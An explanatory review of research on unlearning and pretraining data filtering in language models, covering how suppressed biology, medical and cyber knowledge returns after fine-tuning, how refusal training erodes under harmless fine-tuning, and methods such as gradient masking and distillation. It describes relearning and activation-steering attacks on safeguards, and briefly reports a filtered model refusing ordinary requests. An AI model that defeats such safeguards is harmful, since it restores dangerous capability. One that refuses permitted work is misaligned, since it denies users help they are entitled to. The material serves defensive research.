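Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU supplies questions from subject groups that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions left from 3,260 after strict filtering for overlap.
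- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth.

The model had learned the facts in the first three datasets during pretraining, while Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They split each dataset into five groups of 157 facts, using four (628 facts) as T and one as V. They made the model unlearn the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions, to check whether it knew the facts and not just a particular wording.

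They tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure of success was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, the forgotten dates were still largely recoverable.

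The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because a model could get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 65% and the retrained one 57%, the rate would be 88%, but the retrained model would have 80% of the original's margin above chance, which would still be most of the knowledge.

In one control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above chance, so it learned little about V from T.

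For the opposite control, they hid birthdays in a known place. They taught the facts by training only the first half of the model's layers, until the model reached 98% accuracy, and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays, so the unlearning had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than stop the model from giving any. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%.

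Successful recovery is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was present, but failed recovery doesn't show that it was absent. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing 628 facts might not recover the other 157. Recovery can also fail because the attacker chose poor settings. Deeb and Roger had to search a wider range of learning rates and training lengths to test RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but they did recover the knowledge.

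### The birthdays exception

The recovery rate for birthdays was still high with RMU, but it was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. That is close to no recovery. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a 35% recovery rate would mean about 35% accuracy, close to the 31.2% reached by the model that had never learned the birthdays.

An error in the dataset had hidden this exception. In the first version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and training on T recovered the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found and replaced them. With the corrected data, most of the birthdays no longer came back after those two methods. The results for the three pretrained datasets didn't change.

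Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If they are right, researchers who fine-tune a model on invented facts, such as TOFU's fictional authors, and then unlearn them may overestimate how well the same method would remove virology learned in pretraining.

The hidden-birthdays control makes real removal more plausible. It also used gradient difference, but only on the second half of the layers, and the birthdays came back, so the test can evidently recover birthdays that are still in the model.

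Unlike the other facts, the birthdays were both random and recently taught, and a model may store random facts in isolation. But the exact years of historical events are also largely unconnected, and those came back, so randomness probably doesn't fully explain why the birthdays did not. Scattering invented birthdays through the pretraining data would separate the effect of randomness from the effect of recent teaching.

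Facts taught by fine-tuning aren't always easy to remove, either. Hu and colleagues taught a model an excerpt from Harry Potter and used gradient ascent to remove it, but the excerpt came back. Many of the TOFU names also came back in the experiments by Yoon, Hong and colleagues.

Kaleem found signs of the same thing with a smaller version of the T-and-V test, training Qwen3 on half of the forgotten people and testing it on the rest. The model unlearned with RMU gained clearly more than the never-taught model, with an AUROC of 0.82. The AUROC for NPO was only 0.58 to 0.61, a difference small enough that it could be noise, since Kaleem ran the test on a single never-taught model.

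### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by how much other knowledge it damages and whether further training reverses it. They compare accuracy E before unlearning (weights θ₀), after unlearning (θᵤ) and after retraining (θᵣ):

$$\Delta_u = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_u), \qquad \Delta_r = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_r)$$

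Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is close to zero. Together, these two distinctions give four regimes.

| Regime | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Only the target knowledge suffers | It returns |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Performance collapses generally | It returns |
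| Irreversible, catastrophic | Performance collapses generally | It stays low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Only the target knowledge suffers | It stays low |

The last regime is the goal of unlearning. The two catastrophic regimes can look alike until someone retrains the model. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 successive deletion requests. At a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, and retraining brought it back to 80.8%. At ten times that rate, accuracy fell to zero and reached only 2.1% after retraining. But accuracy on the retain set was then 1.8%, so the model had lost nearly everything.

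This retraining used the forget set, so the recovery in forget-set accuracy could partly be new learning. The retain set gives better evidence that knowledge survived, because the retraining data didn't include it. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 14.4% to 65.2%, almost its original level.

Xu and colleagues report one "seemingly irreversible" and non-catastrophic case of unlearning, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated text. Retain-set accuracy also dropped sharply, by 14 points, although non-catastrophic unlearning is meant to preserve it. In a milder run, fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%.

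They didn't retrain on any forget-set text in these two runs, although a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The choice of text matters a great deal, as in the biochemistry experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, where the altered passage restored far more than text that resembled the test questions. "Irreversible" therefore means that a particular attempt at recovery failed, and a different attempt might succeed.

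### Looking inside the model

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to examine a model's hidden activations as well as its answers. An unlearning method can remove almost all of the information from the output and still leave it intact in the activations, because what reaches the output depends on the final decoding step, while what the activations contain depends on the layers before that step.

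Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the activations along their two main directions of variation. Before any retraining, the average distance was 9.6 in the low-rate run that later recovered and 133 in the high-rate run that didn't. A large distance was a useful warning of lasting damage, but activations can move a long way without losing the knowledge they carry.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), Lee, Kim and Jo tested whether 20 measures could distinguish 30 models trained on a set of TOFU facts from 30 models trained without them. Two other tools that Xu and colleagues rely on did poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CKA, which compares the geometry of activations, scored 0.648, and Fisher information scored 0.712.

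Lee, Kim and Jo's own measure scored 0.971. They start with a model that knows the fact and replace its activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the correct answer stays probable, the replacement activations still carry the fact. They repeat this with a model that never learned the fact and compare the two losses in log-probability:

$$\text{erasure at layer } l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never trained}}}, \text{ limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

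They then average over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to those that encode it more strongly. One test used a model trained to reply "I don't know" and a question whose correct answer was "historical fiction". Measured erasure was 0.80 with the logit lens, which translates activations directly into token scores, but only 0.21 with activation patching. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations into a form that the later layers of the original model could still read but the logit lens could not.

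These results come from one benchmark and a model with about a billion weights. Probing also has a limit: it can show that a model's activations contain a fact when someone asks about it, but failing to find the fact there doesn't show that it's gone from the weights. Kaleem trained probes to read birth cities from the final layer's activations and tested them on people whose prompts were left out of the probes' training. The probes detected the facts in the models with frozen layers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. In the Qwen3 models unlearned with NPO and RMU, the probes detected little or nothing (0.50 to 0.62), yet the RMU model relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never been taught them.

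#### Activation fragmentation

Most of these measures need another model for comparison. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for signs of knowledge in a single model. They take a question q about a subject and make K copies in which other names replace the identifying ones. They then subtract the average activations for the copies from those for the original question:

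$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(a_i^{(k)})$$

This cancels most of the effect of the wording. If the model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in a similar direction. If it doesn't, they should scatter, which Peleg and colleagues call activation fragmentation. One of their measures splits the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction d of each, scaled to length one, and takes the mean squared distance between batches:

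$$F = \operatorname{mean}_{b \ne b'}\ \|d_b - d_{b'}\|^2$$

F is 0 when all the directions agree and 2 when they are all at right angles.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's fictional authors. The TOFU questions produced more fragmentation in all ten models, with an average gap of 1.20 on this scale. But TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must cover at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. Some of the fragmentation may come from the mixture of subjects rather than from missing knowledge. A comparison with the same number of well-known real authors would help settle this.

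Fragmentation predicted much less reliably whether someone could recover unlearned knowledge. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried four attacks. Greater fragmentation correlated with less recovery through examples placed in the prompt (−0.51). But related measures of scatter correlated with more recovery through activation steering (0.48) and automatically generated adversarial text (0.45). No measure significantly predicted the success of the fourth attack, which tries to detect whether particular text was in the training data.

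A correlation of about 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in rank, and because its sign changes, high fragmentation can't always be treated as safe. The prompt examples recovered almost nothing on average, so there was little for the measure to predict. None of the four attacks used fine-tuning, so they don't show whether fragmentation predicts the return of knowledge after harmless training.

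### Comparison with a model that never learned

Yoon, Jun and No argue that developers should judge unlearning against a reference model trained without the forgotten data, or the closest available substitute. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used invented facts to build such references for 45 combinations of model and random seed.

Matching the reference on familiar questions wasn't enough to show that the knowledge was gone. Some unlearned models matched it closely on the phrasings used in training, but their loss on new phrasings of the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. That makes the facts about 17 times as probable as they would be if the model had never learned them. Kaleem describes this as the same effect as pushing the correct answer's probability too low, but it is the opposite, because a lower loss means a higher probability.

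Yang and Yeung also took models that still had the facts and lowered the output scores of the forbidden answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test of its outputs. They say that passing their main screening test means only "not demonstrably retaining".

A reference model doesn't give an exact standard, because two models trained on the same data differ by chance. Yang and Yeung found that, excluding the most extreme tenth of shifts, retraining a typical model family changed the loss on individual facts by up to 0.93 nats. Smaller differences can't count as evidence of hidden knowledge. On TOFU, even the reference model predicted the forgotten answers fairly well, because it could infer much of them from the style of the remaining data.

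## Does knowledge filtered out of the training data stay out?

Knowledge that a developer filters out of the pretraining data stays out when somebody fine-tunes the model on harmless text. Fine-tuning on text about the missing subject can still teach the model that knowledge, but estimates of how much text this takes vary enormously. The best evidence on both points comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models from scratch and so could compare models that differed only in their training data.

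### How the filters worked

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, called annealing data, contained a much larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, which meant repeating a little of the remaining text.

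The filters started from 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP as examples of the knowledge to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and drop any unrelated to biological risk. They also dropped terms too common in ordinary biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, some as specific as "filoviruses" and some as broad as "bioinformatics".

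The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms. The weak filter did the same for web pages, but it removed such a document from the annealing data only if a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, also flagged it. Using both stages on the web pages as well would add less than 1% to the compute used for training, because the classifier runs only on documents that the word list flags.

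The word list tends to remove too much. On a labelled test set it caught 98% of the target documents, but 42% of the documents it flagged were harmless. When the test set also included ordinary web pages, that share rose to 56%. Some of the papers used to build the list were also the source of the WMDP-Bio questions, an advantage a real developer might not have.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
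|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, harder-to-guess questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, one answer at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Removing about a twelfth of the web documents did little damage that these tests could detect. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The average score was higher with the weak filter, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't evidence that filtering improves a model.

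### What the scores measure

The filtered models show almost no knowledge of the target biology on one version of WMDP-Bio, but keep about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the other. This difference affects any later claim about whether the knowledge came back, because those claims rely on the same test.

WMDP-Bio's answer options contain clues to the correct answer, and not only in their length. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. The three had 405 correct answers in common, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the remaining 868. The model with the weak filter scored 57% and 34%, so guessing accounted for some of its apparent knowledge on the full test.

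Removing the 405 questions doesn't remove every hint, since a fourth model might notice patterns that the first three missed. The answer-by-answer version takes away the chance to compare options. For a question q and a possible answer a, the score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where |a| is the answer's length. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score. Without the division, long answers would lose simply because every extra token lowers the total. This version is also much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full multiple-choice test and 46% here.

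A low score could also mean that the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after screening them with the word list. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap stayed at about ten, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

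An increase of a few points on the test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned any biology. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the WMDP papers to contain false biology and added them to the annealing data, hoping to make the models even more ignorant. On most of their tests, this was more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. The false papers can't have taught the models the right answers, and the researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

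### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia

The main comparison is between the filtered models and the unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations that biology text produces. Before any further training, the two safeguards looked about equally good. Scores were slightly lower with circuit breaking on multiple choice and with filtering on the answer-by-answer version.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText with the same settings. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, while the circuit-broken model's suppression quickly failed. It also failed in a version with latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for attacks by disturbing its activations during training.

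The circuit-broken model had evidently kept the biology it learned in pretraining. Because the models share an architecture and most of their training data, this is cleaner evidence than any comparison between models from different developers. A score near chance doesn't rule out a small amount of learning, but WikiText contains little of the relevant biology.

The experiment compared missing knowledge with suppressed knowledge. It didn't test refusals, because it used base models that nobody had trained to decline anything. The contrast between missing knowledge and refusals comes from comparing this result with those of Qi and colleagues and others, who used different models, data and measures.

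### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

For the adversarial test, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on two passes through the 24,453 WMDP papers, a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. These papers include the sources of the test questions, so an attacker could hardly find better training data. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips.

Every model's score rose, including the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level early in the training, but the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. On the project's blog, O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness, because they don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

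The remaining gap may be smaller for a determined attacker, because the published curves average two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs, and an attacker would use whichever worked best. But some of the rise may come from the same test-taking hints that made false papers raise scores.

The amount of text involved helps explain why the gap persisted. The filter removed 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or roughly 34.5 million, and the attacker put back fewer than 25,000. Many of the removed documents were harmless, but the attacker still restored only a tiny part of what the unfiltered model was trained on. It is not known whether another 25,000 papers would close the gap.

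O'Brien and colleagues also tried to bring out hidden knowledge by searching for changes to a model's activations that would make it answer correctly. This method worked surprisingly well on multiple choice, even against filtered models. It failed on the answer-by-answer version of the test, which suggests that the changes had made the models better at multiple choice without uncovering any knowledge of biology.

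The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for filtering because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". The WikiText result supports this. But an attacker with the relevant papers can teach the model the capability instead. The framework accepts that filtering isn't a complete defence, partly because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt.

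### Removing single tokens

Filtering whole documents removes useful text when only a sentence is unwanted. A filter for medical content, for example, must either discard a whole article about indoor farming because it mentions salmonella once, or let the mention through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the unwanted tokens from each document.

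Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because the models had at most 1.8 billion weights and were too small to show dangerous abilities. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject. Only about 23% of the documents in the training text contained no medical tokens. About half the tokens in the documents that the document filter would discard weren't medical.

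Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a token already marked as medical. They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to predict these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may be a medical or a computer security term depending on the words around it.

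The labels can enter training in two ways. Let m be 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model then minimises

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_{t-1})$$

so it never gets credit for predicting a medical token. With masking, the context x̃ is the original text, and the model still reads the medical words while predicting what follows. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the context as well. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may pick up some of the meaning of medical words from their surroundings. Removal prevents that, at the cost of leaving holes in the text.

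Removal had the larger effect. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Neither kind of filtered model did noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine.

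These effects grew with model size, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

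#### The cost of relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They chose the learning rate that reached this level fastest. For comparison, they applied RMU to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the models needed the following amounts of fine-tuning relative to the RMU model.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
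|---|---|
| RMU | 1× |
| Document filtering | 1.5× |
| Token masking | 3× |
| Token removal | 13× |

Document filtering has a surprisingly small advantage over applying RMU to a finished model. An attacker's job would take only 50% longer if the developer had filtered out whole documents. The two safeguards differ more sharply in how they respond to fine-tuning on unrelated text, which these runs didn't test.

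Larger models also needed fewer tokens to relearn medicine, relative to the computation used to pretrain them. This number fell for every safeguard, but most steeply for RMU. Filtering's lead over RMU therefore grew with scale, even though both took less training to defeat relative to pretraining.

The amount of training a filtered model needs to catch up can be tiny in absolute terms. In *DETER*, a document-filtered model with about a billion weights matched the unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers after 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still trailed on WMDP-Bio after 305 million. The different measures probably explain much of this gap. A model gets better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. So 100,000 tokens may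 be enough to teach a model how medical papers are written without teaching it the medical facts.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model trained without text on a subject might not recognise questions about it, and so might not learn when to refuse. Rathi and Radford examined this with chat versions of their largest models. They trained each one to refuse common health questions and to answer ordinary Alpaca requests, then tested it on new questions of both kinds.

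The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns a simple rule of refusing when the words are unfamiliar. Their probe results are consistent with this. A probe trained on the activations of filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's activations. But in small models trained with token filtering, the probe was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but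 might struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

Filtering and refusal training can thus protect the same model, which matters if refusals are likely to fail later. Rathi and Radford didn't fine-tune their refusing models on harmless data. If they had, and the refusals had disappeared, the models would presumably have gone back to giving useless answers to the questions about botulism.

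### Refusals and filtered knowledge after the same arithmetic

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned several kinds of safeguarded model on GSM8K, then measured the refusal-trained models by their average attack success rate over four sets of harmful requests, and the models with suppressed or missing biology knowledge by the answer-by-answer version of WMDP-Bio.

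| Model | Safeguard | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Refusal training | Attack success | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal training | Attack success | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | Attack success | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | WMDP-Bio | 28.07% | 36.25% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B | Data filtering | WMDP-Bio | 24.63% | 25.19% |

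All three refusal-trained models became much more willing to answer harmful requests, and the RMU model regained some of its biology knowledge, answering 88 more of the test's 1,076 questions correctly. The filtered model answered six more correctly, a rise of about half a percentage point, which is well within what chance would produce. Longer training can't explain the RMU model's recovery, because it recovered within the first pass through the arithmetic data, and the refusal-trained models had only one pass.

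The results agree with the pattern across separate studies, but the comparison isn't controlled. The filtered model was pretrained differently from all the others and was weaker than Zephyr, scoring 43% on MMLU against Zephyr's 57%. No model in the table had both safeguards, and nobody measured the refusal-trained models' knowledge or the filtered model's willingness to comply.

In the same experiments, Shang and colleagues compared SmolLM2 with SafeLM 1.7B, a related model whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages before pretraining, turning some into safe explanations and others into refusals or moral lessons. Both models had received the same later safety training. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised SafeLM's attack success rate only from 0.16% to 0.80%. This complicates any simple division between behaviour and knowledge, because refusals can apparently survive harmless fine-tuning if the model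 was trained on them throughout pretraining.

SafeLM is also much less capable than SmolLM2, which makes the result harder to interpret. It scores 27% on MMLU, barely above guessing, compared with 50% for SmolLM2, and solves 5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 32%. Some of its safety may come from being unable to write an answer that a judge would count as harmful.

A direct test would give one filtered and one unfiltered model the same refusal training, then fine-tune both on the same harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues have already released both kinds of model, so the expensive part, training them from scratch, is done. If the two lost their refusals equally, biologists could check whether the filtered model's answers were useful.

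## Can knowledge be removed durably without a perfect filter?

Knowledge can probably be removed durably without a perfect filter, though the evidence comes from small models. Two recent methods removed knowledge almost as durably as filtering without needing an accurate label for every document, and a third made filtered models harder to retrain. All three act during pretraining or repeat a large part of it. A fourth method edits a finished model and takes very little compute, but the evidence that it erases anything is weaker.

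Every filter misses some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to filter the Spanish stories out of a set of English and Spanish children's stories, then trained small models on the rest. The models became much better at predicting Spanish when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way around this problem called gradient routing. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, arranges training so that text on the subject mostly changes that part, and deletes that part after training. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

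They divide the weights into a removable set, θ_f, and the rest, θ_r. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, they compute the gradient of the loss ℓ as usual and then zero the part that would change the rest of the network:

$$g = \big(\nabla_{\theta_f}\,\ell,\ 0\big)$$

This backward mask keeps labelled text on the subject from changing θ_r, but the rest of the network could still learn to rely on the removable weights, θ_f, for ordinary tasks. The forward mask prevents that by setting θ_f to zero when the model makes predictions on text known to be about other subjects, so the model learns to work without those weights.

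| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Removable set only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the removable set | All except the removable set |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Unlabelled text can change any weight, so a document the filter missed could still add knowledge of the subject to the permanent weights. In practice, most of the learning happens in the removable weights. Once these specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text changes them much more than unlabelled English text does.

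Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks through. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

#### Relearning biology

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the articles classed as biology, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted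 new biology articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the unfiltered model | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the training set, or about 137 million. An attacker therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, while RMU failed after about a tenth of it.

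The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered models at general knowledge, so it might just have been a slower learner. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier versions of the filtered models that matched it on general knowledge. In that comparison, the masked model needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the model with the weak filter. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only suppressed.

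Masking is therefore about as durable as filtering, and its main advantage is how much neighbouring knowledge it preserves. Shilov and colleagues measure each loss as the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could skip and still perform as well. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, the loss was 38% with masking and 67% with the strict filter. It was only 7% with the weak filter, but that model also predicted biology better than the masked model did. On general knowledge, the loss with masking was about 5%, while both filtered models outperformed the unfiltered one because they spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

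A developer could also keep the model from before the deletion for trusted users such as medical researchers. With the standard settings, that model was poor at biology, as if it had lost 85% of its training compute. Looser masking cut this loss to 30% but left more biology knowledge in the public version.

### Copying behaviour into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, less expensive models. The student's weights φ change so as to minimise the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

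$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\ \|\ p_{\phi}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to separate what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the English-only model.

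When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on Korean, the student that had previously been trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the student with new weights, which learned it at about the same rate as the English-only model. The result was similar when the researchers removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

The bilingual model can achieve a low distillation loss by blocking its Korean, since the loss depends only on its predictions. The new network starts with no Korean to block and learns almost none from the teacher's predictions. Distillation transfers only what shows in the teacher's outputs, so hidden knowledge stays in the old weights. This also means that the student can learn any unwanted knowledge the teacher still reveals.

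#### Starting from a suppressed model

A developer who already had an English-only model would not need this procedure, so Lee and colleagues replaced that ideal teacher with models they had treated with gradient difference, RMU or a method that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the forget set. They distilled each one into a randomly initialized network, using the original pretraining text without labels. The unlearning step needed labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

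The distilled models relearned far more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a perfectly filtered model. The test was demanding because Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and, at each stage, counted whichever rate had recovered the most. Distillation helped least when RMU had removed multiplication and division. That teacher was also poor. It solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right.

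The drawback is cost. The student took as many training steps as the original model, so the developer pays for pretraining twice. Lee and colleagues also tested a less expensive version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to wipe out. More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair. With α at 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At the strongest settings, the removal was as durable as filtering and used 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

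The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues had enough compute for only 300 million tokens of repair training, or 0.015% as many. With α at 0.25, the model resisted relearning the WMDP material better than models with unlearning alone, but it lost about five points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. With α at 0.6, its MMLU score stayed at 25%, the level expected from guessing. A developer with more compute could probably repair the model properly, but nobody has shown this for a model of that size.

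### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The *DETER* researchers start with a filter and add suppression. A classifier ranks educational web pages by medical content, and the researchers remove the highest-ranked pages until they have taken out 20% of the training tokens. They train on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. Leaving aside how the optimiser rescales the gradient, that step is

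$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

where L_med is the ordinary prediction loss on the medical pages, η is the current learning rate and c is a multiplier between 3 and 5. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute.

To measure durability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted new PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

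| Model size | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With gradient ascent, relearning the removed knowledge took three times as many tokens in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. The trend is encouraging but not exact, because the researchers used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering in the largest model and pretrained each model only once. Even the highest relearning total was small, at about 0.01% of the tokens used for pretraining.

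The timing of gradient ascent seems to matter a great deal. In a model with 521 million weights, applying it to the finished model increased the training needed to relearn the removed knowledge by only 6%. Spreading it through pretraining, with the same documents, multiplied that amount by 13.5. *DETER* does not establish why.

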